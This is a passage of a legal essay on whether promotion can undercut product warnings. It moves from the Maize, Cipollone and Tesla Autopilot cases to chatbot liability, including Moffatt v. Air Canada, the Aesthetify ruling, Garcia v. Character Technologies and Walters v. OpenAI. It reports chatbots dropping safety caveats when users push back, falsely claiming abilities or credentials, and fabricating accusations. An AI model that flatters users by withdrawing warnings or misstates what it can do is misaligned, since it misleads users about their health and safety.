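In *Maize v. Atlantic Refining Co* (1945), Chief Justice Maxey wrote for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that the company could have foreseen that a product name containing "SAFETY" would lull users into a false sense of security. He thought the word was so prominent that it made the caution "seem of comparatively minor import". He found it understandable that a woman busy cleaning rugs might not read everything on the can.

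The name weakened the warning partly because it was printed in large letters, as any brand name that size would have. But the word "Safety" also suggested that the product was safe, which the caution was meant to correct. Someone who read it had less reason to look for a warning, or to think that a warning in small type was about a deadly poison. The caution did little to change that impression because it mentioned neither illness nor death.

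The jury awarded $10,000 in all to Maize's estate and family, and the court upheld the award. Atlantic had argued that it had no legal relationship with her because it sold the fluid to her brother's employer for that company's own use. Maxey answered that the duty to avoid foreseeable harm does not depend on a contract. He also refused to hold that ignoring the caution automatically made her negligent.

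Atlantic also relied on a Missouri decision about the same chemical, in which the court ruled for the seller because other manufacturers used a similar label and the Surgeon General had approved it. Maxey disagreed, writing that neither competitors nor the Surgeon General could set the standard of care in Pennsylvania. California judges later took a similar view of the FDA's label for Chloromycetin.

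Maxey's decision came 19 years before *Love v. Wolf*, so the idea that a sales message can defeat a warning is older than the drug cases. The idea was simpler in Maxey's case, because the jury had to decide whether the can as a whole gave people adequate warning. Nobody claimed that an adequate warning had later lost its force, and the warning may have been too weak whatever the product was called.

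The court also required much less proof of influence than some judges have since required in drug cases. Maxey cited no testimony about what Maize had read or believed. This is easier to defend than letting a jury infer that a branded calendar had influenced a doctor, because the name on the can Maize was using was a claim about safety.

### Why the claim about cigarette advertising failed

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942. From 1966, federal law required a health warning on every cigarette pack sold in the United States. She and her husband sued three cigarette makers in 1983. She died of lung cancer in 1984, and their son took over the case after her husband also died. One of the family's claims was that the companies had tried to "neutralize" the warning through their advertising. This claim is close to overpromotion, except that the advertising was aimed at smokers instead of doctors.

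The companies answered that federal law preempted the claim. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law has no effect if it conflicts with a federal one or if Congress has barred the states from regulating the subject. Because people who sue manufacturers over injuries mostly rely on state law, a federal statute can block a claim that might otherwise have succeeded.

Congress had put a clause of this kind in its cigarette laws. The 1965 version prohibited only requiring a "statement" about smoking and health in advertising for properly labeled cigarettes. In 1969 Congress replaced it with a broader clause that barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of those cigarettes.

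In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), Justice Stevens of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the 1965 clause did not preempt damages claims but that the 1969 clause preempted the neutralization claim. That claim depended on a state rule against playing down the dangers of smoking in advertisements. He wrote that such a rule is "merely the converse" of a rule requiring warnings in advertisements, and that the 1969 clause preempted both.

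Stevens wrote that he was expressing no opinion on whether the family's claims were valid under state law, and he assumed for the sake of argument that they were. His reasoning gives the theory some support, because it treats playing down a danger and failing to warn of it as two sides of one duty. He pointed out that regulators had long seen the connection. Under an FDA rule, for example, a label on a hazardous substance did not comply if anything else on it "negates or disclaims" the required warning. The word "Safety" on a can of carbon tetrachloride might well have broken that rule.

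Only three other justices joined this part of Stevens's opinion, but two more would have preempted all of the family's claims, so six justices voted against the neutralization claim. The other three thought Congress had not clearly preempted any of the family's claims.

Seven justices agreed that some other claims could go ahead. One was for breach of an express warranty, a factual statement or promise by the seller that becomes part of the bargain. Stevens gave the example of a manufacturer that promises to pay a smoker's medical bills if she develops emphysema. The company, rather than the state, has imposed that duty. Claims of intentional fraud survived because they rest on a general duty not to deceive, rather than one specific to smoking. A claim that the companies had conspired to mislead the public also survived.

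A smoker could therefore still sue over a false statement or a broken promise in an advertisement, but not over an advertisement that only made smoking look healthy and glamorous. This limit excluded much of what overpromotion covers. The Parke, Davis salesmen who told doctors about the FDA's clearance may have been telling the literal truth, so a claim that requires a lie might have failed against them. But the limit came from the wording of one cigarette statute, and a company in another industry can use this defense only if Congress has passed a similar clause for its products.

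### Tesla's warnings and its sales message

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 miles per hour, although Autopilot's limit on that road was 45. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

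Tesla had given McGee several pages of warnings in the owner's manual, which he could open on the car's touchscreen. Tesla told drivers never to depend on the cruise control to slow the car enough, and said that relying on it to avoid a collision could result in serious injury or death. Each time McGee turned on the steering feature, he got a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over.

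Tesla had also claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. He also said that the radar would detect any dense object the car was about to hit, even an alien spaceship, and that the car should not hit it.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, but he testified that he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of drivers using the car without their hands. He expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

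### What the judge left to the jury

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for design defects and failure to warn, among other claims. Tesla asked for judgment without a trial, but Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused it on the design defect and failure-to-warn claims in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

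Under Florida law, a manufacturer doesn't have to warn of an obvious danger. Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous to look away from the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she held that a jury could find that danger was not obvious. She pointed to Musk's statements and to the name Autopilot, which arguably implied that the car could do more than it could. Because the test is what an average consumer would understand, it didn't matter whether McGee had heard Musk's statements.

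McGee's knowledge could still have ended the claim, since he admitted that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes. Bloom compared him to a captain who is in charge of a ship but believes the first mate can take over. Similarly, in the drug cases, a doctor could know about a risk and still give it too little weight.

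Bloom treated the on-screen messages as instructions because they did not mention injury or death, and instructions do not satisfy the duty to warn in Florida. The warnings in the manual seemed clear and accurate, but McGee had never read them. That usually defeats a claim in Florida, because better wording cannot help someone who doesn't read it. There is an exception if the manufacturer is to blame for the failure to read, and an expert for the plaintiffs had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access. Bloom left this question to the jury too.

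She considered Tesla's promotion at the earlier step of deciding whether drivers needed a warning at all, and counted it as evidence that they did. She did not hold that it had cancelled the warnings in the manual. A claim modeled on *Stevens* would have been awkward, because nobody can be persuaded to disregard a warning they have never seen. An argument closer to *Maize* would be that people who believe a car will brake for them have little reason to open the manual.

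Bloom dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither Benavides nor Angulo had relied on anything from Tesla.

Evidence that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers was limited. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, had concluded that the name could lead drivers to trust the system too much. But the plaintiffs' expert conceded that she had no study or data showing that the word confused users. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself, which Bloom called a significant number. McGee knew he had to drive the car but thought it would stop for an obstacle. The survey did not measure that mistake, which may be more common.

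Tesla had stronger evidence that the warnings were not working on McGee. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut off 23 times because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of it. In *Incollingo v. Ewing*, the Pennsylvania court had let a jury fault a drug maker that kept the same warning while doctors widely ignored it, whereas Tesla had data on the individual driver.

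### The verdict and Tesla's defense

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, 67%. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, so the jury put the total losses at about $129 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

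After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It called McGee's driving the sole cause of the crash and argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. According to Tesla, he received one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds, including a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. Tesla added that Musk had been talking mostly about future cars and had cautioned that Autopilot did not respond to stop signs.

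Tesla's best point about the manual was that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his previous cars either. If so, an easier format would probably have made no difference. This doesn't address the complaint that the messages he did see left out the danger. It also doesn't fully explain Musk's claim about radar, which was about cars already on the road and obstacles in general.

The verdict is weak evidence that a jury blamed Tesla's promotion. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, monitored drivers more closely, designed the emergency braking differently and warned people better. As Tesla pointed out, the verdict does not show which of these arguments the jury accepted. Tesla also reported that Bloom had barred the use of Musk's statements to justify punitive damages because McGee had never heard them. It complained that the plaintiffs'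 lawyers used the statements to inflame the jury anyway.

Bloom upheld the full award in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Because this dispute is about the size of the punishment, the appeals court could settle it without addressing warnings.

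### California's ruling on the names

California dealt with Tesla's product names more directly. In December 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers by advertising driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge had proposed suspending the company's licenses for 30 days. Instead, the department gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and announced in February 2026 that Tesla had done so.

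The department's approach resembled deception law, where the test is the overall message a reasonable consumer takes away. It did not have to show that either name had caused a crash or that a particular driver had believed it. The ruling therefore supports the view that a name can mislead people even when the seller explains elsewhere that they must stay alert, but it is not evidence of why McGee reached for his phone.

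Buyers seeking refunds can face a harder task than a regulator. Tesla argues, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, that there is no proof every buyer in the lawsuit saw the disputed statement on its website. This is much less of a problem when the disputed claim is in the product's name, since nearly every buyer will have seen it.

### When the user is the one who disregards the warning

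In all three cases, the seller had warned of a danger and was accused of giving people a reason to take it lightly, but the courts used that accusation for different purposes. In *Maize*, the name helped show that the warning was inadequate from the start, and in the Tesla case, the promotion helped show that the company had a duty to warn. Only the cigarette claim closely matched the drug cases, in which promotion undoes a warning that may have been adequate, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether that claim was sound. None of the three courts clearly held that promotion can cancel an adequate warning to a consumer, although the reasoning in *Maize* comes close.

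The absence of a doctor also changes who is to blame for ignoring a warning. In *Stevens*, the doctor's carelessness did not excuse the company. But users who carelessly ignore a warning themselves can recover less or nothing. The jury in Cipollone's case found that Liggett had failed to warn her properly before 1966. It also found that she had knowingly and unreasonably accepted the danger and was 80% responsible, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for his own losses, though an appeals court later ordered a new trial on several issues.

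Benavides and Angulo did not have this problem because they were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that a driver with McGee's share of the blame would collect nothing in most states. If McGee had been injured and lost $10 million, he could have recovered $3.3 million from Tesla in a state that simply divides damages by fault, but nothing in a state that bars recovery by anyone who is mostly to blame.

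A company's promotion can help a user's case, because believing the company's reassurance is less careless than ignoring a warning for no reason. Maxey used the name Safety-Kleen this way to explain why Maize might not have read the caution. But the argument gets weaker as the warning gets clearer, and Tesla could point to McGee's admission that he had to watch the road.

A California case might have tested how far the argument can help a driver. Genesis Mendoza died in 2023 when his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck blocking a highway lane. His family argued that the name Autopilot and Musk's statements had misled buyers about what the system could do. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria found the name misleading in a pretrial ruling and let the family's claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. Tesla settled before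 trial, so no jury decided how much blame belonged to a driver who had believed the name.

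## Do a chatbot's replies count as its maker's promotion?

A chatbot's replies probably don't usually count as its maker's promotion, at least in the sense that courts gave the word in the drug cases, although a reply that plays down a warning can have much the same effect as a sales visit. Courts in Germany and a tribunal in Canada have treated a chatbot's words as those of the company that runs it, but a company can be responsible for a statement that isn't a sales message. Someone harmed after a retraction may do better with a claim about false information or the chatbot's design, although those claims also have problems.

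### Advertising the model

The rule on overpromotion covers a company's ordinary advertising much more easily than the model's replies. Suppose the apixaban user had chosen the chatbot because of a commercial in which a patient asks it about tablets, gets a confident answer and cancels a doctor's appointment. The company would have approved that commercial to win customers, and the commercial would encourage people to disregard the notice that the AI is no substitute for a professional. A court could apply *Love v. Wolf* with few changes. The user would still have to show that they saw the commercial and that it influenced them.

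The commercial would undercut the standing notice, but it would weaken the caveat about apixaban much less. The user saw the commercial before reading the caveat, and a later reply withdrew the caveat. To blame promotion for that withdrawal, the user would have to persuade a court that the reply was itself promotion.

### The sales representative and the assistant

The table compares the drug companies' sales representatives with an assistant that retracts a caveat.

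| Feature | Sales representative | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks for whom | An employee presents the company's position | Software writes the reply, and no employee chooses the words |
| Commercial motive | To sell more of the drug that the warning is about | To keep people using the assistant; the company doesn't sell the drug |
| Instructions on objections | Management tells staff how to answer worried doctors | Training and general instructions shape the reply, usually without a script for the particular objection |
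| Timing | Sometimes years after the warning, and before the doctor sees the patient | One message after the warning, while the user is deciding |
| Tailoring | A pitch to a doctor about patients in general | An answer to one user's doubt about their own treatment |
| Record | Few notes and poor memories | A full transcript, if somebody keeps it |

The assistant fits the worry behind the rule better than the sales representative does when they are compared on timing, tailoring and records, but the sales representative better fits the word "promotion" on the other three features, and the difference in motive matters most.

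A Parke, Davis salesman praised the drug that the warning was about. The chatbot's maker sells the assistant and earns nothing if the user stops taking apixaban, so its interest is in whether the user likes the answer and comes back. A reply therefore promotes the company's product most clearly when it builds trust in the assistant. For example, a chatbot that falsely claims to be a pharmacist gives the user a reason to rely on it despite the standing notice not to. "You will probably be fine" promotes the product less clearly, because it plays down the danger of another company's drug.

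The user can reasonably answer that the assistant indirectly promotes itself when it takes back the advice to "ask your doctor first". The main danger of a medical chatbot is that people will act on its bad answers, and that advice is partly a warning about this danger. Taking it back encourages the user to rely on the assistant's answers instead of the doctor's.

Training a chatbot can also resemble instructing a sales force. Parke, Davis wrote letters encouraging its salespeople to counter doctors' worries. An AI developer is unlikely to have written an answer to "I've skipped doses before and was fine", but it may have rewarded replies that please people during preference training. A sales manager who pays staff according to how happy doctors are after each visit should expect some of them to play down side effects, even if the manager never tells them what to say, and could be careless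 for ignoring that risk.

### The case for treating a reply as promotion

The best argument for counting the replies as promotion is that a chatbot that retracts its warning does what the courts feared in the drug cases, but more directly. Dr. Wolf received warning letters in 1952 and the brochures that reassured him in 1958, while the apixaban user reads both the warning and the reassurance within a minute or so. The reassurance also addresses the user's own reason for doubting the warning, which a branded calendar or a journal advertisement could not do.

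The user also almost certainly read the caveat, because they argued with it. Many claims about warnings fail because the intended reader never read the warning. George McGee never opened the manual in his Tesla, and Dr. Trostler had not read the package insert for Zoloft. A company whose user replied to the warning would struggle to argue that a better one would have gone unread.

The transcript supplies much of the individual proof that was missing from drug claims such as Kay Patteson's. The apixaban user could produce the exact messages, in order and timestamped. A reply such as "OK, I'll stop them tonight" would also be good evidence that the chatbot influenced the user, because it was written before anyone had thought of a lawsuit.

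Nobody could repeat a 1958 sales visit to see what the salesman would have told a doctor who raised no worries. But an expert could run the blood thinner conversation hundreds of times, with and without the user's objection, if the company still had the same version of the model. Suppose the chatbot kept its advice to call the doctor in 95 of 100 conversations without the objection and 40 of 100 with it. That drop of 55 percentage points would be strong evidence that the retraction was a pattern in the model's behavior rather than a fluke. It would not show whether this user would have called the doctor if the chatbot had not retracted its advice.

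The chat record can help the company too. It may show that the user had already stopped taking the tablets, or had asked the question five times until an answer suited them. A screenshot of a single reply would leave this out, so a court should want to see the whole conversation.

### Who is responsible for the words

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and it replied that people who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and asked for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

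In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

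Air Canada lost even though the correct policy was one click away, which suggests that an accurate statement elsewhere doesn't always make up for a wrong answer in the conversation. But Air Canada never filed the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so Rivers didn't decide whether a disclaimer would have protected it. A general chatbot also isn't the obvious authority on blood thinners the way an airline is on its own fares. And because the claim was for a fare difference, Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was promotion.

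A German case came closer to that question. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered that the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist training. All three answers ended by asking whether the user would like to book an appointment.

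German law prohibits misleading "commercial acts", which include conduct directly and objectively connected with promoting the sale of a service. Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its acts, because the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from accurate text on the company's website. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, pointing to how easily the company had fixed the problem after the association complained. Its contractor had told the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question included the German word for a medical specialist, and had added a filter to block that word in replies. The judges concluded that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for its answers, even though nobody could explain how it had produced each one.

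Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges found no basis for this. They thought many consumers place special trust in a computer's answer because they see machines as less prone to error than people. They added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to distrust it. The same reasoning would weaken a defense based on "AI can make mistakes".

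In this case the replies were promotion because the chatbot was praising the qualifications of the people whose treatments it was offering to book. The apixaban reply came with no sales offer. The Hamm judges were also deciding whether to prohibit a misleading statement, so nobody had to prove that a patient had believed it and come to harm. Because the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral, the judges expressly left open what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. The remark "I've skipped doses before and was fine" is slanted in this sense. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the company could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

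Air Canada and Aesthetify used chatbots to serve their own customers, but a Munich court applied similar reasoning to a company that makes the AI. LG München I (2026) held that Google is directly liable for false statements about businesses in the AI summaries that appear with its search results. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the company could not use the legal protection for hosts of other people's material. ASIS International reported that the judges also found that a disclaimer telling users to verify the information was not enough to protect Google. Google said it would appeal.

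DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision as of June 2026. California addressed part of the issue in AB 316, which it passed in 2025. Under that law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly to blame. An AI company could therefore argue that the apixaban user was partly to blame for choosing the answer they preferred.

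### The case against treating a reply as promotion

A company may be responsible for words that nobody chose, but the lack of a choice can still matter in deciding whether the company was at fault. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.*, the court called excessive prescribing the "desired result" of the sales campaign. It would be hard to argue that an AI company wanted a stroke patient to stop taking apixaban. A plaintiff doesn't need to prove that the company wanted the harm, because overpromotion is a form of negligence. But the plaintiff would have to show what the company knew, or should have known, about how its model responds to objections.

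A recent defamation case shows one way to prove knowledge. Robert Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. The parties treated him as a public figure for the motion, so he must eventually prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google*, refused to dismiss the claim at an early stage, partly because Starbuck says he sent Google's legal department two notices before the statements at issue. Employees can have the required knowledge without writing the false statements themselves, if they learn that the system keeps producing such statements and do nothing. Google accepted for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not rule on that question.

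The apixaban user also, in effect, asked for the reassurance. That doesn't settle the matter, because doctors who raised the danger of Chloromycetin were also asking the salesmen for an answer. But those doctors were worried about the drug, and the salesmen pushed them towards using it, whereas the apixaban user was already looking for a reason to stop, and the assistant went along. A company could fairly argue that its chatbot followed the user's decision rather than causing it. The user's best response is that the first answer had discouraged stopping and the second removed that discouragement.

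The hardest objection for a user's lawyer to answer may be that a chatbot's replies are the service itself, whereas a salesman's pitch is separate from the drug he sells. A patient can take the drug without ever hearing the pitch. If every reassuring reply counted as promotion, the term would mean little more than "mistake", because the rule would cover almost any wrong answer that made a user less careful.

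Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, makes a version of this argument about Character.AI's characters. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he says a character's insistence that it is a real person "isn't marketing at all" but part of the editorial content.

Some replies are promotion. A chatbot is selling when it offers to book a treatment, and it is advertising itself when it tells users they can trust it more than their doctor. A sensible limit would be to count a reply as promotion when it encourages the user to buy something from the company or to trust the assistant more than the company recommends in its own notices. The false claim to be a pharmacist would qualify. "You will probably be fine" would qualify only if discouraging a call to the doctor counts as promoting the chatbot, which I doubt many judges would accept.

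### What other claims would require

A claim for negligent misrepresentation treats the reply as false information. The requirements that Rivers used are a useful guide, although American states have their own versions. The user must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

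The apixaban user could argue that "you will probably be fine" was misleading even though it was literally true, because it implied that a few skipped doses had shown that stopping was safe. Reasonable reliance would be harder to prove, because the user had just read a warning from the same chatbot, whereas Moffatt had no reason to think the airline's chatbot was wrong. The company would also point to the terms of use, under which the user agreed not to treat the chatbot's output as professional advice. The user could answer that the second reply appeared to consider their history, which made it look like a better-informed version of the first.

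Express warranty depends on a factual claim or promise by the seller, and it fits this reply poorly. A prediction about the user's health is not obviously a promise about the chatbot, and a subscriber had agreed to pay before the reply appeared. American warranty law also deals mainly with goods, and many people use chatbots for free. An advertisement promising that the model checks every medical answer against drug labels would support a warranty claim much better.

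A design defect claim would focus on the model's tendency to drop warnings when a user pushes back. Under the American Law Institute's third *Restatement*, the user would generally have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. That could be a model that keeps its caveat about stopping a blood thinner unless the user supplies relevant information about the danger. The user would need evidence that the company could have built such a model and that it would have kept the advice to call the doctor in this conversation.

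The company could respond that the alternative would cause other injuries. A model that never changes its advice might tell a patient to keep taking apixaban after a surgeon has said to stop it before an operation. The user's expert would have to test the alternative on good objections as well as bad ones. This is demanding, but it addresses the real fault more directly than debating whether the reply was a sales pitch, and it doesn't require anyone at the company to have intended to reassure the user.

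Courts may soon have to choose among such theories in a medical case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a complaint in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Design defect claims usually require a product, and American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. The best-known ruling on how this applies to chatbots came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He became deeply attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024.

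In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The companies had asked for dismissal before either side had gathered evidence, so Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about what the characters wrote to her son. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, that users couldn't exclude indecent content, and that the company had programmed characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

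It isn't clear which side of this line a retraction would fall on. The sentence "you will probably be fine" is an expression, but the tendency to drop a warning whenever someone objects looks more like a feature of the app, because it can appear in conversations about drugs, electrical wiring or tax. The user should therefore base the claim on the tendency and cite the sentence as an example. However, an expert can identify a retraction only by reading what the model wrote, which supports Goldman's complaint that the line is illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that the app's design is part of the developer's own expression.

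Conway also allowed a claim that the company had deceived users by developing and promoting characters that insisted they were real people. This part of the ruling is closest to overpromotion, because it lets a plaintiff treat what a character writes as a deceptive practice by the company. The characters' statements were about what the product was, like the false pharmacist's, not reassurances about an outside danger. Conway relied on the allegation that Garcia's son thought the characters were real, because Garcia had not alleged that he believed the therapist characters held real licenses.

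The failure-to-warn claim also survived. The defendants had argued that Garcia had to allege that she monitored her son's use of technology or habitually read software warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority for this requirement and accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

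Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether the characters had deceived Sewell, or whether a defect or deception had caused his death. The ruling is a trial judge's view of one complaint, so other courts can disagree.

### Whether the replies are protected speech

The defendants' broadest argument in Florida was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Their motion, described in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, relied on a long line of cases dismissing negligence and product claims against media companies over allegedly harmful speech. They also argued that users have a right to receive what the characters write.

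Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words a language model strings together express anything. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave content decisions to an AI.

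Goldman calls this plainly wrong, since stringing words together is what speech is. He thinks the judge could have questioned who was speaking, but not whether there was speech. His criticism is persuasive on that point. If a company wrote "you will probably be fine" in a pamphlet, nobody would doubt that it was speech, and a chatbot's user reads the same sentence. But speech can still lead to liability, since courts award damages for fraud and defamation, which people usually commit with words.

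The First Amendment protects commercial advertising less than other speech and does not protect misleading advertising. A user who persuades a court that a chatbot's reply was promotion would therefore weaken the company's First Amendment defense. If the company argues that the reply was editorial content, it would strengthen that defense and undermine the claim of overpromotion, but it would also be accepting that the words were its own. The defendants in *Garcia* avoided some of this difficulty by emphasizing listeners' rights.

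Other courts still have to address the question. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University urged a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

### Whether Section 230 gives immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user posts dangerous medical advice on a social network, a reader harmed by it generally can't sue the network as though it had written the post. An AI company could try to use the same protection, which the National Law Review lists among the defenses courts may have to consider in the consolidated California cases against OpenAI.

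Section 230 looks like a weak defense when a chatbot takes back a safety warning, because the model generates the reply. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* makes this point in comparing chatbots with social networks, where the disputed material is often a user's post. Reason reported that Chris Cox, a former congressman who helped write Section 230, agrees that it would not protect chatbot output, though the magazine described the issue as hotly debated.

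A company's best argument would be that the user supplied part of the content. The apixaban user did bring up the skipped doses, and the assistant based its answer on them. *Bouck v. Meta*, a 2026 federal ruling on scam advertisements that people had made with Meta's AI tools, suggests that this argument may not be enough. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that the court found it plausible to call such material "the creation of Meta" where the algorithm had selected text or images that the scammers had not explicitly requested. The model, not the apixaban user, supplied the conclusion that stopping would probably be safe.

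## What have chatbot cases said about contradicted warnings?

Courts have said little so far about chatbots that contradict their own warnings, and the clearest ruling favored the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, even though ChatGPT had abandoned a correct caveat during the conversation. Most of the other disputes are still allegations. People and agencies accuse chatbots of posing as licensed therapists, promising confidentiality or discouraging a sick man from seeing a doctor, while the companies' notices told users not to rely on the chatbots.

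### How ChatGPT dropped a caveat about a lawsuit

Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand, a news site about gun rights, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is one side's argument, but it cites the chat logs line by line.

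Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then pasted a link to the complaint into a new conversation. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not "read or retrieve any documents". This was a good caveat, since that version of ChatGPT couldn't open links. It added that he should consult a qualified legal professional.

Riehl pasted the same link again without comment. ChatGPT apologized, said it had reviewed the document, and gave a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link, ChatGPT answered yes and identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

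Riehl's pushback was weaker than that of the user in the blood thinner example, who at least mentioned having skipped doses before. Riehl only repeated the link, which gave ChatGPT no reason to think that it could now read the file. The caveat was also about ChatGPT's own abilities, so the reply that withdrew it contained a false claim about the product as well as about a lawsuit.

ChatGPT repeated part of the caveat later, when Riehl asked for news reports about the case. It answered that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the case was filed. But when Riehl correctly objected that the summary had nothing to do with the document, ChatGPT insisted that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters, even though it had earlier backed down when he repeated the link.

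Throughout the conversation, a line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had seen a similar warning when he signed up or logged in, and he had accepted terms that told users to check the output, including by having a person review it. In an earlier brief, OpenAI argued that it "clearly and consistently" told users about these limits. That described the notices fairly but not the conversation, in which ChatGPT gave opposite answers about whether it could read a document.

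### Why OpenAI won

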